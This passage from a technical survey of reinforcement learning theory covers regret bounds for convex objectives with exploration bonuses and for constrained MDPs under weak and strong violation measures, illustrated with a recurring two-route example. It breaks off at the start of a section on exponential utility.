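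Nash welfare also shows that planning relies on concavity, while the regret proof relies on the Lipschitz condition. The product is not concave, so the agent plans with its logarithm, which is concave and has the same maximiser. The logarithm's slope is unbounded near zero, so the regret proof uses the product instead.

Mandal and Gan plan by treating each combination of an action and a plausible distribution as a separate action. For Gini welfare their method takes time of order n^O(n), which they hoped to improve. Rosenberg and Mansour's polytope removes the difficulty. With weights that decrease from the worst-off person upwards, Gini welfare is a positive combination of the sums of the j smallest returns, for j from 1 to n. Each of these sums equals the largest value, over all numbers t, of

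j·t − Σ max(0, t − Vᵢ), with the sum over people i,

which a linear program can express with n + 1 extra variables. The whole plan is then one linear program whose size grows only polynomially with n, S, A and H.

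## Convex objectives with exploration bonuses instead of a search over models (2019–2026)

An optimistic agent that searches over all plausible models has to solve a large convex problem every time it replans. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the problem has two million variables that jointly describe the model and policy, and a general-purpose solver has to process them many times. Backward induction in a single estimated model needs one pass of about two million multiplications. It can't optimize a nonlinear objective directly, but applying it to a series of linear approximations is often enough.

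### The slope of the objective as a temporary reward

Suppose the agent wants to maximise a concave function F of its occupancy measure. The partial derivative of F with respect to each entry is the rate at which F rises as that state-action pair becomes more probable. The agent can treat the partial derivatives at the current occupancy measure as rewards and find the best policy for them by backward induction. If no policy has a higher expected total of these rewards than the current one, the current policy already maximises F, because F is concave.

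In the two-route example, suppose an agent wants to maximise the entropy of the final state and currently gambles half the time. It ends in M, G and B with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The slope for each state is −log of its probability, apart from a constant, so the temporary rewards are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61. Gambling earns 1.37 on average and the sure route earns 0.69, so the agent should gamble more often. But if it gambled every time, the entropy would fall from 1.03 to 0.67 nats. The slopes are accurate only near the current policy, so the agent has to take small steps and recompute them. When it gambles with probability p ≈ 0.66, both routes earn 1.085 and it stops changing its policy.

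Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, used the Frank–Wolfe method to take these steps in the discounted setting. Their agent keeps a weighted collection of policies and draws one before acting. In each round, it estimates the visit frequencies of this mixture of policies, computes the objective's slopes there, finds the best policy with those slopes as rewards, and adds that policy to the collection with a small weight η. Each round closes a fraction η of the gap to the optimum, up to an error of order βη², where β limits how fast the slopes change. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes about (β/ε)·log(1/ε) rounds, regardless of the number of states.

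Entropy must be smoothed first, which makes β grow with the number of states and with 1/ε. With 10 states and an accuracy of 0.1 nats, the guarantee requires about 2.2 million rounds of planning.

When the transitions are unknown, the planner works much like R-MAX and keeps its transition counts from one temporary reward to the next. Estimating the visit frequencies takes more episodes, because the agent runs fresh ones in every round. Ignoring the discount factor and logarithms, the method needs S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ episodes. With the same 10 states and ε = 0.1, the S³/ε⁶ term alone is a billion.

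Tarbouriech and Lazaric (2019), in *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, applied the idea to measurement. Suppose a mobile station has to estimate the average pollution at several sites, and some sites give noisier readings than others. The squared error at a site is roughly its noise variance divided by the number of readings, so the agent minimises the average of σ²(s)/q(s) over states, which is convex in the visit frequencies q(s). The agent knows the transitions but not the variances, so it is optimistic only about the objective. Its temporary reward is an upper confidence bound on σ²(s), divided by q(s)², which is high at sites that it has rarely visited or that may be very noisy.

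They prove that the loss above the optimum shrinks like t^(−1/3) after t steps. In bandit problems, where the agent can sample any site directly, the rate is t^(−1/2). An agent that has to travel between sites must follow each policy long enough for its visit frequencies to approach the policy's long-run frequencies, so it can update the policy less often.

For unknown transitions, Tarbouriech and Lazaric only sketched a method. Since the temporary objective is an ordinary reward, the agent could use UCRL2's confidence set and extended value iteration. They expected the same rate but left the regret proof to future work. The sketch relies on the agent trying every state-action pair in proportion to time, but the objective doesn't encourage this because it counts visits to a state regardless of the action. The same year, Cheung's *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning with Vectorial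 Feedback and Complex Objectives* combined Frank–Wolfe, UCRL2 and delayed slope updates into an algorithm with vanishing regret for a related long-run problem with unknown transitions.

### Entropy as a prediction game

Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, avoided estimating visit frequencies separately. Their algorithm, EntGame, sets up a game between a forecaster, which predicts which state-action pairs the agent will visit, and the agent, which earns log(1/predicted probability) for each pair it visits. The value of this game is the maximum entropy. The forecaster bases its predictions on counts of past visits, with a small number added to each count. The agent plans by backward induction with exploration bonuses, as in UCBVI, and plays one episode before both sides update.

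The agent's reward is, apart from a constant, the slope of the entropy at the pooled frequencies of all its past visits. It doesn't have to know how often its current policy visits each pair, so it needs no extra episodes. Tiapkin and colleagues compare the number of episodes that each method needs to come within ε of the largest sum of per-step entropies, after converting the older results to episodes with transitions that vary by step:

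| Method | Episodes, apart from constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Hazan and colleagues | H⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ |
| Toc-UCRL2 (Cheung) | H⁴S²A/ε² + H³S/ε³ |
| EntGame | H⁴S²A/ε² + HSA/ε |
| RegEntGame | H²SA/ε² + H⁸S⁴A/ε |

RegEntGame adds entropy regularisation to the agent's planning. The leading term of its sample complexity bound is smaller than the number of samples an agent needs to prepare for every possible reward function, so maximum-entropy exploration needs fewer samples when the allowed error is small enough. But with 10 states and 10 steps, RegEntGame's bound is better than EntGame's only when the allowed error is below about one millionth.

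Low entropy loss in this sense does not imply low regret. EntGame's guarantee applies to pooled visits, and its policy in each episode is deterministic, so its regret in the two-route example would keep growing. To keep regret low, the agent has to adjust the action probabilities within each policy, as mirror descent does.

### Greedy planning when only the noise is unknown

Moreno, Brégère and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent*, found a version of mirror descent that backward induction can solve. For a convex loss F, let cₕ(s,a) be its slopes at the current occupancy measure. The next policy minimises τ times the expected total of these slopes, plus a penalty for moving away from the current policy π:

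E[ Σₕ log( π′ₕ(aₕ|sₕ)/πₕ(aₕ|sₕ) ) ],

where π′ is the new policy, the expectation follows π′, and τ is the step size. UC-O-REPS instead penalises changes in the joint list of probabilities, and its projection requires a numerical solver. Here the penalty at each step depends only on the action probabilities in the current state, so a Bellman recursion still holds:

Qₕ(s,a) = −cₕ(s,a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′|s,a)·(1/τ)·log Σ πₕ₊₁(a′|s′)·exp(τ·Qₕ₊₁(s′,a′)),

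with the outer sum over next states and the inner one over actions. The new probability of action a is proportional to πₕ(a|s)·exp(τ·Qₕ(s,a)). If the agent currently takes each of the two routes half the time, and their values are 0.6 and 0.5, a step with τ = 1 raises the probability of gambling to about 0.525.

The online method, Greedy MD-CURL, makes one such update per episode and treats the estimated model as exact, with no confidence set or bonus for rarely tried actions. Greedy planning failed in the two-route example because one unlucky gamble could end the agent's data collection, but Moreno and colleagues assume an environment where this cannot happen. The next state is g(s,a,noise), where the agent knows the function g but not the distribution of the noise, which does not depend on the state or action. For example, a company that charges electric cars knows how a battery fills but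 not when drivers will arrive and leave.

Every step then gives the agent a noise sample that improves its predictions for all state-action pairs, including those it has never tried. Regret is of order LH²√K up to logarithms, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss at each step. The number of states appears only inside a logarithm.

In 2023 the team also reported sublinear regret for fully unknown transitions, but Moreno and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the method achieves this only when g is known. In the earlier experiments, greedy planning worked on two tasks with unknown transitions. The agent explored without a bonus in both, because the objective was entropy in one and random pushes moved the agent around in the other.

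### The part of the regret that needs exploration

The 2025 paper *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* drops the assumption about g. As in Rosenberg and Mansour's setting, the convex loss may change arbitrarily between episodes, and the agent sees each episode's loss only after the episode ends. The loss is a sum of H functions, one per step, each with Lipschitz constant L. For ordinary losses between 0 and 1 per step, L = 1 and the total is at most H. Transitions vary with the step.

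The analysis compares the agent's policy πₖ with any fixed policy π. The difference between their true losses is the sum of

- the model error, which is the loss of πₖ in the true model minus its loss in the estimated model P̂, and
- the policy error, which is the loss of πₖ in P̂ minus the loss of π in the true model.

The Lipschitz argument for a fixed objective bounds the model error by L times the sum of the confidence widths along the agent's path, each multiplied by the number of steps remaining. The widths shrink as the agent visits the corresponding state-action pairs, so the total is of order LH²S√(AK).

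The policy error is harder to bound because it also compares two models. Moreno and colleagues linearize the loss and split the error again, into two parts. The first is the difference between the linearized losses of πₖ and π inside P̂. Mirror descent keeps it at order √K even though P̂ changes between episodes, because each new observation changes the estimated transition frequencies less as visits accumulate. The second is the difference between the losses of π in the two models. It is also a sum of confidence widths, but over the state-action pairs that π visits, which the agent may never try. Those widths need not shrink, so the sum can grow in proportion to K.

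The two-route example shows the problem. Let the loss be 1 minus the reward, and suppose the agent's only gamble failed. The agent then estimates that gambling loses 1, so it settles on the sure route, which loses 0.5. In the estimated model, it does better than the policy that always gambles by 0.5 per episode. But that policy's true loss is 0.4, which the model overstates by 0.6, so the agent's true regret is 0.1 per episode. Without more gambles, the estimate and the regret per episode stay the same.

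### A bonus that cancels the unseen error

Moreno and colleagues subtract a bonus from the slopes before each mirror-descent update:

bₕ(s,a) = L·(H − h)·√(2S·log(SAHK/δ)/N),

where N is the number of times the agent has tried a in s at step h, or 1 if it never has. The square root is an L1 confidence width, and the factor H − h counts the later steps that a wrong transition can affect. The agent therefore treats rarely tried actions as less costly. Anyone implementing the method should note that the published pseudocode has the wrong sign for both the slopes and the bonus, while the text has the right one.

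The bonus was chosen to make two terms cancel. Write B(π) for the expected total bonus of policy π in the estimated model. Mirror descent now guarantees low regret for the slopes minus the bonus, so in terms of the slopes alone,

total loss of πₖ − total loss of π ≤ (order √K) + Σₖ B(πₖ) − Σₖ B(π),

with all losses measured in P̂. The error in the model's prediction for π is at most Σₖ B(π), by the definition of the bonus. Adding it to the right-hand side cancels the last term. Only the bonuses along the agent's own path remain, and those shrink as it collects data. Under the standard regret argument, optimism ensures that the planned value is at least the optimum in every episode. Here the cancellation does that job, and it works only for the sum over episodes.

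The total regret is of order

L·H³·S^(3/2)·√(AK),

up to logarithms. This is H√S times the bound for a search over models. The extra factor arises because the agent computes its bonuses under the estimated occupancy measure, while its visits follow the true one. The largest bonus is of order LH√S, and the total distance between the two occupancy measures is of order H²S√(AK). Their product is the bound. With 10 states and 20 steps, the factor is about 63, so the agent would need 4,000 times as many episodes for the same guaranteed average regret.

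Part of this seems avoidable by capping the bonuses at 2L(H − h), which would remove the factor √S from the argument above. An L1 distance is at most 2, so a bonus of that size is always enough for the cancellation.

The uncapped bonuses are very large in practice. In the two-route example with 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the bonus for the gamble starts at about 12, although the loss in an episode is at most 1. It takes about 14,000 gambles to fall to 0.1, the difference between the routes.

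Moreno and colleagues tested the method in an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms, with a door between each adjacent pair. The agent started in a corner and had 40 steps per episode. In one task, it had to spread its final position over three targets, and it learned to do this much faster with the bonus than with Greedy MD-CURL. In the other, it had to reach a target while avoiding certain cells, and only the agent with the bonus reached the target within 1,000 iterations. Each objective stayed fixed throughout. The greedy method was the only competitor, so the experiments show that exploring helps but not how bonuses compare with a search over models.

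### Observing only the value of the objective

So far, the agent has seen the whole loss function after each episode. Moreno and colleagues also consider an agent that learns only the value of the loss at its true occupancy measure. One episode's trajectory would not reveal this value, but a large fleet of vehicles following the same policy might.

The agent can still estimate a slope by changing its policy slightly at random. In one dimension, it moves up or down by a small distance x with equal probability, multiplies the observed loss by +1 or −1 accordingly, and divides by x. The result is close to the slope on average. The distance x must be large enough to limit the noise in the estimate but small enough to keep the agent near its intended policy. The best choice of x gives regret of order K^(3/4), so halving the average regret takes 16 times as many episodes, compared with four times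 as many when regret is of order √K.

When the transitions are unknown, the proof also assumes that every action in every state leads to every other state with probability at least some ε > 0. This rules out the two-route example and almost any map where the agent moves one cell at a time. The regret bound grows like 1/√ε, and ε can't exceed 1/S. A different method removes the assumption and keeps the K^(3/4) rate, but requires the agent to know the transitions. It is still unknown whether a practical method can reach √K regret. For ordinary expected losses, where the agent sees the loss of each state-action pair it visits, Moreno and colleagues obtain √K with unknown transitions.

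### From counts to features

Visit counts are of little use when there are so many states that the agent rarely sees one twice. Lin and colleagues therefore assume that the transitions have the form

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ·M·ψ(s′),

where φ and ψ are known lists of d and d′ features, and M is an unknown matrix. With ten features of each kind, the agent has to learn 100 numbers, regardless of the number of states. The objective is fixed and known, and the transitions are the same at every step.

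In each round of their framework, OCUPO ("optimistic concave utility policy optimization"), the agent estimates M by regression, estimates its occupancy measure, and uses the slopes of the objective at that estimate as temporary rewards, which Lin and colleagues call pseudo-rewards. It computes the value of its current policy for these rewards, adding a bonus for unfamiliar combinations of features. It then multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × the action's value) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If each state-action pair had its own feature, the bonus would be proportional to 1/√(1 + N(s,a)), much like a count-based bonus.

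The occupancy measure is manageable to estimate because at each step it depends on the previous step only through the average features there, a list of d numbers. In the on-policy version, the agent plays a batch of new episodes with each policy and averages the features it observes. Accuracy ε requires about 1/ε² policies and about 1/ε² episodes for each, so the total number of episodes is of order ε⁻⁴.

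The off-policy version plays one episode per policy and keeps all earlier data. Older policies visited different states, so averaging features over their data would give the wrong average for the current policy. Lin and colleagues solve this with backward feature regression. Let g(s) at step t be the average features at a later step h if the agent is in s at step t and follows its current policy. At t = h, the policy determines g directly. For earlier steps, g satisfies the same recursion as a value function, with a list of features in place of a reward, and the agent estimates each average over next states by regression on all past transitions. This works because what follows an action in a given state doesn't depend on which policy chose it. In the two-route example, if 60 of 100 old gambles succeeded, the agent can predict that a new policy that gambles two-thirds of the time will end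 in G with probability 0.4.

Reusing data reduces the total to order ε⁻², but it requires further assumptions. Each policy now depends on the same data that the agent uses to evaluate it, so the estimates must be accurate for every policy the agent might produce. Repeated updates can make policies arbitrarily complicated, so after each update the agent projects its policy onto a simpler class, such as policies whose log-probabilities are linear in some features. The final mixture is within order ε + ε_proj of the optimum, where ε_proj is the loss due to the projection, which more data don't reduce. Preparing the projection may take one pass over all states and actions, but later computation does not depend on their number.

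Both versions also need the objective's slope in each entry of the occupancy measure to depend only on that entry and at most a few others, as it does for entropy and for the squared distance from an expert. They need a smoothness constant β too, because the agent computes slopes at an estimated occupancy measure while the proof uses the slopes at the true one. The number of episodes in the off-policy bound grows with β².

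That is a serious limitation for entropy. Lin and colleagues keep the amount of smoothing fixed, so the ε⁻² rate holds for the smoothed objective. To get within ε of the true maximum entropy, the agent would have to smooth less as ε shrinks. The general bound then requires about ε⁻⁴ episodes and again depends on the number of states, through β. Moreno and colleagues avoid this because their proof takes the slopes where the algorithm does, in the estimated model, and so needs only the Lipschitz constant, which grows logarithmically as the smoothing decreases.

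The same ε⁻² rate holds in linear MDPs, where the agent knows φ but not ψ. The agent must estimate a separate list of d numbers for each next state, and it sets the list to zero for states it has never reached. This estimation introduces a factor of d³ (1,000 for ten features) in the part of the bound that involves β.

### What the search over models still does better

The table compares the main methods for convex objectives, apart from constants and logarithms.

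| Method | Objective | Regret | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC-O-REPS | may change | LH²S√(AK) | numerical projection with HS²A variables |
| Moreno and colleagues (2025) | may change | LH³S^(3/2)√(AK) | one backward pass |
| Lin and colleagues, off-policy | fixed | order √K, plus K·ε_proj | about H²/2 regressions |

For expected reward, a bonus can replace the search over models without loss, because Neu and Pike-Burke's duality converts one into the other. Nobody has proved a similar equivalence for convex objectives, and the known regret bounds are worse with bonuses. In a small environment where each episode is expensive, such as a medical trial, searching over models is the safer choice. With hundreds of states and episodes that are easy to simulate, the bonus method's backward pass is probably worth the weaker guarantee.

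Searching over models also covers more objectives, such as Nash welfare, because its regret proof for a fixed objective doesn't need concavity. The bonus method's proof uses convexity when it replaces the loss with its gradients. Without convexity, following the gradients may lead to a local optimum that is far from the best policy.

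## Constraints on expected costs (2020–2026)

A search over models can also handle constraints, because a limit on expected cost is one more linear inequality on the agent's list of probabilities. But at first the agent doesn't know whether the policy it computes keeps to the limit. Most work since 2020 concerns how the agent should act until it knows.

A constrained MDP gives each state-action pair a cost dₕ(s,a) as well as a reward, and sets a limit α on the expected total cost of an episode:

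maximise Σ qₕ(s,a)·rₕ(s,a) subject to Σ qₕ(s,a)·dₕ(s,a) ≤ α,

with both sums over steps, states and actions. There may be several kinds of cost, each with its own limit. In this section, rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so their totals are at most H, and the transitions vary with the step.

### Why the best policy may randomise

In the two-route example with a limit of 0.2 on the probability of ending in B, the best policy gambles half the time and earns 0.55. State B has a cost of 1 and the other states have a cost of 0, so a gamble has an expected cost of 0.4.

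Replacing the cost limit with a penalty λ per unit of cost does not remove the need to randomise. The gamble is then worth 0.6 − 0.4λ and the sure route 0.5, so the agent always gambles when λ is below 0.25 and never does when it is above. At exactly 0.25 the two routes tie. Backward induction can therefore find the right λ but not the right proportion of gambles. With one constraint, a mixture of two deterministic policies is always enough, because each corner that the constraint creates lies on an edge of the original polytope.

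### OptCMDP: optimism about costs as well as rewards

Efroni and colleagues' main algorithm, OptCMDP, uses the same list of probabilities qₕ(s,a,s′) that describes the model and policy together. The confidence set limits each next-state probability separately. If the agent must also learn the rewards and costs, it uses the upper end of each reward's confidence interval and the lower end of each cost's. The resulting linear program has about HS²A variables.

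Without the low cost estimates, the program may have no solution. Suppose that the sure route also led to B, with probability 0.2, and that three of the agent's first ten tries ended there. The estimated cost would be 0.3 for the sure route and perhaps 0.4 for the gamble, so no policy would meet the limit in the estimated model. If the planner may instead choose any plausible model and the lowest plausible costs, it can choose the true model, so every policy that truly meets the limit also meets it in the program. This includes the best such policy, so the planned value is at least the optimum.

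The other steps of the standard regret argument also hold, but planned and true values must be compared twice, once for reward and once for cost. The planned cost is at most α, so the true cost exceeds α by at most the summed confidence widths. Reward regret and total violation therefore have the same bound, which Efroni and colleagues give as √(SΓH⁴K), where Γ is again the largest number of possible next states (their N).

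This formula omits the number of actions, A, and the bound can't hold without it. The hard cases behind the √(H³SAK) lower bound have very few next states per action, so with enough actions they would contradict the formula. Adding up the widths gives H²√(ΓSAK). *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also includes A when it restates the result as H²S√(AK).

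OptCMDP-bonus plans in the estimated model alone, adding a bonus to each reward and subtracting it from each cost. This reduces the linear program to HSA variables. With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, the number of variables falls from 4,000 to 400. The leading term of the regret bound stays the same, but the term that doesn't grow with K becomes much larger. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and all constants equal to 1, it rises from about 26,000 to 220 million. For expected reward, the agent avoids this increase by capping the computed values at H during backward induction. A linear program over visit frequencies has no values to cap, and Efroni and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm could do the equivalent.

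### Adjusting a price instead of solving a linear program

Both programs require a lot of computation when there are many states, so Efroni and colleagues also studied algorithms that learn the weight λ on cost, known in optimisation as a Lagrange multiplier or dual variable. In OptDual-CMDP, the agent uses optimistic backward induction to find the best policy for reward minus λ times cost. It then raises λ if the planned cost exceeded the limit and lowers it otherwise. OptPrimalDual-CMDP requires even less computation because the agent only evaluates its current policy and shifts its action probabilities slightly towards better actions, rather than planning afresh.

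The regret and violation bounds again grow like √K, but for a weaker measure. Suppose the agent in the two-route example already knows the environment, starts with a price of 0.24 and changes it by 0.1 times the excess cost. It gambles, which exceeds the limit by 0.2, so the price rises to 0.26. It then takes the sure route, which is 0.2 under the limit, so the price returns to 0.24 and the cycle repeats forever.

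| | Episodes with "gamble" | Episodes with "sure" | Total over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost minus limit | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Positive part only | 0.2 | 0 | 100 |
| Optimal reward minus reward | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Positive part only | 0 | 0.05 | 25 |

Weak regret and violation sum the signed differences, while strong regret and violation sum only the positive parts. This agent is perfect by the weak measures, although it breaks the constraint in every other episode. OptCMDP's guarantees are for the strong measures. Its proof bounds each episode's error separately by a nonnegative sum of widths, so the bound does not rely on errors cancelling across episodes.

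Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, observed such cycles when they simulated the primal-dual algorithms on a randomly generated problem with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. Changing the learning rate changed how fast the policies oscillated but did not reduce the size of the swings. They also point out that if the total strong violation is V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. For example, if V = √K and K, the number of episodes, is one million, at most 1% of episodes can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more.

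How much the difference matters depends on the application. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each episode to decide whether to gamble also gambles about 500 times in 1,000, and both agents end in B about 200 times. But if each episode is a different patient, the alternating agent exposes half of the patients to a risk of 0.4, while the coin-tossing agent exposes all of them to a risk of 0.2. Strong violation measures this risk before the coin toss. An agent with zero violation can still reach B.

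### Breaking the limit in order to learn

An algorithm with small strong violation can still exceed the cost limit in some episodes, and optimism about costs makes this likely. After 60 successes in 100 gambles, the plausible success probabilities ranged from 0.46 to 0.74. An optimistic agent plans as if a gamble ended in B with probability 0.26, and calculates that it can gamble in 0.2/0.26, or 77%, of episodes. The true expected cost is then 0.31, above the limit of 0.2. The agent earns 0.577, more than the best safe policy, so its reward regret in that episode is negative. After 1,000 gambles with the same success rate, the true expected cost is still 0.224. When the objective is expected reward, an optimistic mistake reduces the agent's own reward, but a mistake about costs may harm someone else.

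A learner that is pessimistic about costs assumes that a gamble ends in B with probability 0.54. It gambles in 37% of episodes, at a true expected cost of 0.148, and earns 0.537. Even before its first gamble, it can assume that the gamble is certain to fail and still gamble in 20% of episodes, because the sure route is known to have no cost. Without a policy known to be safe, it could not guarantee safety in the first episode.

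*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) turned this into an algorithm for unknown transitions, OptPess-LP. The agent must already know a policy and its expected cost, which must be below the limit by some slack ξ > 0. The agent adds a penalty to the estimated cost of rarely tried actions and a bonus to their estimated reward. It follows the known policy until that policy's penalised cost is at least ξ/2 below the limit. From then on, it solves a linear program for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose penalised cost is within the limit. With high probability, no episode breaks the constraint.

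Pessimism breaks the second step of the standard regret argument. The best policy may use up the whole limit, so its penalised cost may exceed the limit by some amount e, and the planner can no longer choose it. But the planner could follow the known safe policy with probability m and the best policy otherwise. The safe policy has at least ξ/2 of slack left after penalties, so this mixture is allowed if

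m/(1 − m) = 2e/ξ.

Mixing loses at most mH in reward. If the reward bonuses along the best policy's path add up to 2He/ξ, the mixture's bonuses total at least (1 − m)·2He/ξ = mH, which offsets the loss, so the planned value is again at least the optimum. This makes the reward bonus about H/ξ times the penalty, and the same factor appears in the regret, which is of order H³√(S³AK)/ξ.

A bonus this large doesn't help while the agent is still confined to its safe policy. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it kept to the safe policy for so long that regret was still growing linearly at the end of their experiments. Their algorithm, DOPE ("doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration"), keeps the penalties and bonuses and also lets the planner choose the most favourable transition model. Safety still holds because the penalty covers the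 possible difference between that model and the true one. The regret bound falls by a factor of √S, to H³S√(AK)/ξ.

In one test, a device had to keep a buffer of up to 20 media packets from running empty while using a fast connection for at most half of the 10 steps on average. OptCMDP had the lowest regret but exceeded the limit substantially. DOPE never exceeded it and stopped using its safe policy much earlier than OptPess-LP did. Even so, the theoretical upper bound on the length of this initial phase is about S²AH⁴/ξ² episodes, where ξ is the slack. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this is 80,000 episodes for a slack of 5 and two million for a slack of 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

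Yu and colleagues found a small error in DOPE's proof, which needs penalties that never increase as data arrive, and corrected the penalty. They also used the law of total variance to remove a factor of √H from the regret bound. Their algorithm, DOPE+, has regret of order H^2.5·S√(AK)/ξ, which is within a factor of √S of the lower bound when ξ is proportional to H. But the published constants make it impractical. Its penalty contains a term larger than 10⁴H²S²/N, where N is the number of visits to a state-action pair. With 10 states and 10 steps, this term exceeds 1, the largest possible cost of a step, until N reaches about 100 million.

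### Prices without cancellation

Efroni and colleagues left open whether an algorithm that updates Lagrange multipliers could also achieve low strong regret and violation. The question had practical importance because such algorithms underlie much of practical safe reinforcement learning.

Müller and colleagues answered it by changing the objective slightly so that the Lagrange multiplier λ and the policy converge. They reward the agent for the entropy of its action choices, weighted by a small number τ, and add τλ²/2 to the quantity that the update of λ minimises. In the two-route example, the gambling probability then falls smoothly as λ rises, instead of jumping from 1 to 0 at λ = 0.25. With τ = 0.01, the agent gambles in 50.6% of episodes at the stable point and exceeds the limit by about 0.0025. Removing this excess requires τ to shrink as K grows, but a smaller τ slows convergence.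 Their best compromise gives strong regret and violation of order K^0.93. At that rate, halving the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes.

The algorithm requires that a safe policy with some slack exists (Slater's condition). That policy need not be known, but the step sizes in the theorem depend on the slack.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reached √K by dropping gradual price changes. Their price takes only two values. It is zero if the current policy meets the optimistic estimate of the constraint, and (H + 1)/Ξ if it doesn't, where Ξ is the largest slack any policy can achieve. For a policy that gambles with probability p, the price-adjusted reward in the two-route example is then

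0.5 + 0.1p for p up to 0.5, and 0.5 + 0.1p − 15·(0.4p − 0.2) above it.

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.55. No unsafe policy can score higher than the best safe one, so, apart from estimation errors, regret measured this way is never negative and one episode's regret cannot offset another's. The rewards change between episodes because the penalty weight does, so the agent updates its policy with a method designed for arbitrary changes. The agent must know Ξ in advance. For one constraint, the violation bound in the units used here is H⁴S√(AK), which is H² times OptCMDP's. The method needs less computation than OptCMDP, but its guarantee is much weaker for long episodes.

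Liu and colleagues had already combined Lagrange multipliers with pessimism in 2021 by tightening the limit slightly in each episode. The method's total violation stays bounded however long the agent learns, but only by the weak measure, because a margin that is large enough in total can still be too small in particular episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) adds margins to the stabilised method and shrinks them slowly enough to cover the expected error at each point in time. Strong violation is then constant up to logarithmic factors, again without a known safe policy. However, strong regret is of order K^(5/6), or 100,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √K, so the method is worth using only where a violation is far worse than lost reward.

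### What a safe start is worth

For agents that may never break the limit, the sharpest result so far concerns the slack in the denominator of the regret bound. The designer's known safe policy may be only barely safe, even when a much safer one exists. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, let the agent look for a safer starting policy before it pursues reward. Their setting also allows the losses, which replace rewards, to change arbitrarily between episodes.

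During the search, the agent repeatedly picks the policy that has the most slack under optimistic estimates, and computes an upper bound w on its cost. If w exceeds the limit α, the agent follows the known policy, with cost at most β, for the whole episode with probability

(w − α)/(w − β),

and the new policy otherwise. With w = 0.54, α = 0.2 and β = 0, this is 63%, which leaves the same 37% for gambling as before. The search ends once the agent has a policy whose guaranteed slack is at least half of its optimistic estimate of Ξ. That policy then replaces the original one as the safe fallback.

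The regret is of order √K/Ξ + 1/(ξΞ), apart from factors of S, A and H, where K is the number of episodes, ξ is the slack of the known policy and Ξ is the slack of the safest policy. If ξ is 0.01 and Ξ is 0.2, this bound is 5,500 after a million episodes, compared with 100,000 for a bound of √K/ξ.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays safe in every episode can improve on the dependence on K, ξ and Ξ, except by logarithmic factors. The √K/Ξ term arises because the agent cannot tell from K episodes whether a good action's expected cost is exactly at the limit or about 1/√K above it. To be safe in both cases, the agent has to choose worse actions with probability about 1/(Ξ√K) in every episode. The other term arises because an agent that is barely safe can only rarely try anything new.

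The table uses one constraint and omits constants, logarithms and most lower-order terms. Violations count only positive excesses.

| Method | What the agent must know | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | nothing beyond the limit | H²S√(AK) | H²S√(AK) |
| OptPess-LP | a safe policy and its cost | H³√(S³AK)/ξ | 0 |
| DOPE | a safe policy and its cost | H³S√(AK)/ξ | 0 |
| DOPE+ | a safe policy and its cost | H^2.5·S√(AK)/ξ | 0 |
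| Zuo and Stradi | a safe policy and a bound on its cost | H³S√(AK)/Ξ + H⁵S³A/(ξΞ) | 0 |
| Stradi and colleagues | the largest slack | H⁴S√(AK)/Ξ | H⁴S√(AK) |
| Zuo, Wang and He | the slack of some safe policy | order K^(5/6) | nearly constant |

Other recent work changes the constraint or the setting. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends zero violation to environments described by features instead of state counts, and the agent uses its safe policy only a logarithmic number of times. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the expected cost at each step, so the agent can't offset a dangerous step with a cautious one later in the episode. It allows violations during exploration and bounds their total, so a safe policy from the start state must exist, but the agent doesn't need to know it.

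## Exponential utility and risk measured at every step (2020–2026)

A policy can meet a limit on its expected cost and still do very badly in some episodes. Risk measures account for this variation, but most of them break the Bellman recursion. The agent can keep the recursion by using exponential utility or by applying a risk measure at every step.

### The utility and its recursion

The exponential utility of the return R is

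(1/β)·log E[exp(βR)],

where β replaces the λ of the earlier examples. For small β it is close to E[R] + (β/2)·Var(R), so a negative β penalises variance and a positive β rewards it. In the two-route example, the gamble's return has mean 0.6 and variance 0.24. With β = −2, the approximation gives 0.36 and the exact utility is 0.366. The agent prefers the sure route once β is below about −0.81.

Howard and Matheson showed in 1972 how to plan for this objective when the transitions are known. The recursion is

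Qₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + (1/β)·log Σ Pₕ(s′|s,a)·exp(β·Vₕ₊₁(s′)),

with the sum over next states, and Vₕ(s) is again the largest Qₕ(s,a).

Marthe and colleagues proved that exponential utility and the expectation are the only continuous measures of an undiscounted return that backward induction can optimise exactly in every MDP. Quantiles such as the median are not continuous, but backward induction cannot always optimise them exactly either, because they fail the independence property. Storing the entire return distribution for each state, as distributional reinforcement learning does, does not enlarge the class of measures that can be optimised this way. Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. For example, recursions for the first two moments give the variance of a fixed policy's return. With discounting, the agent can still optimise exponential utility by backward induction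 if it changes β from step to step.

### RSVI: adding or subtracting the bonus

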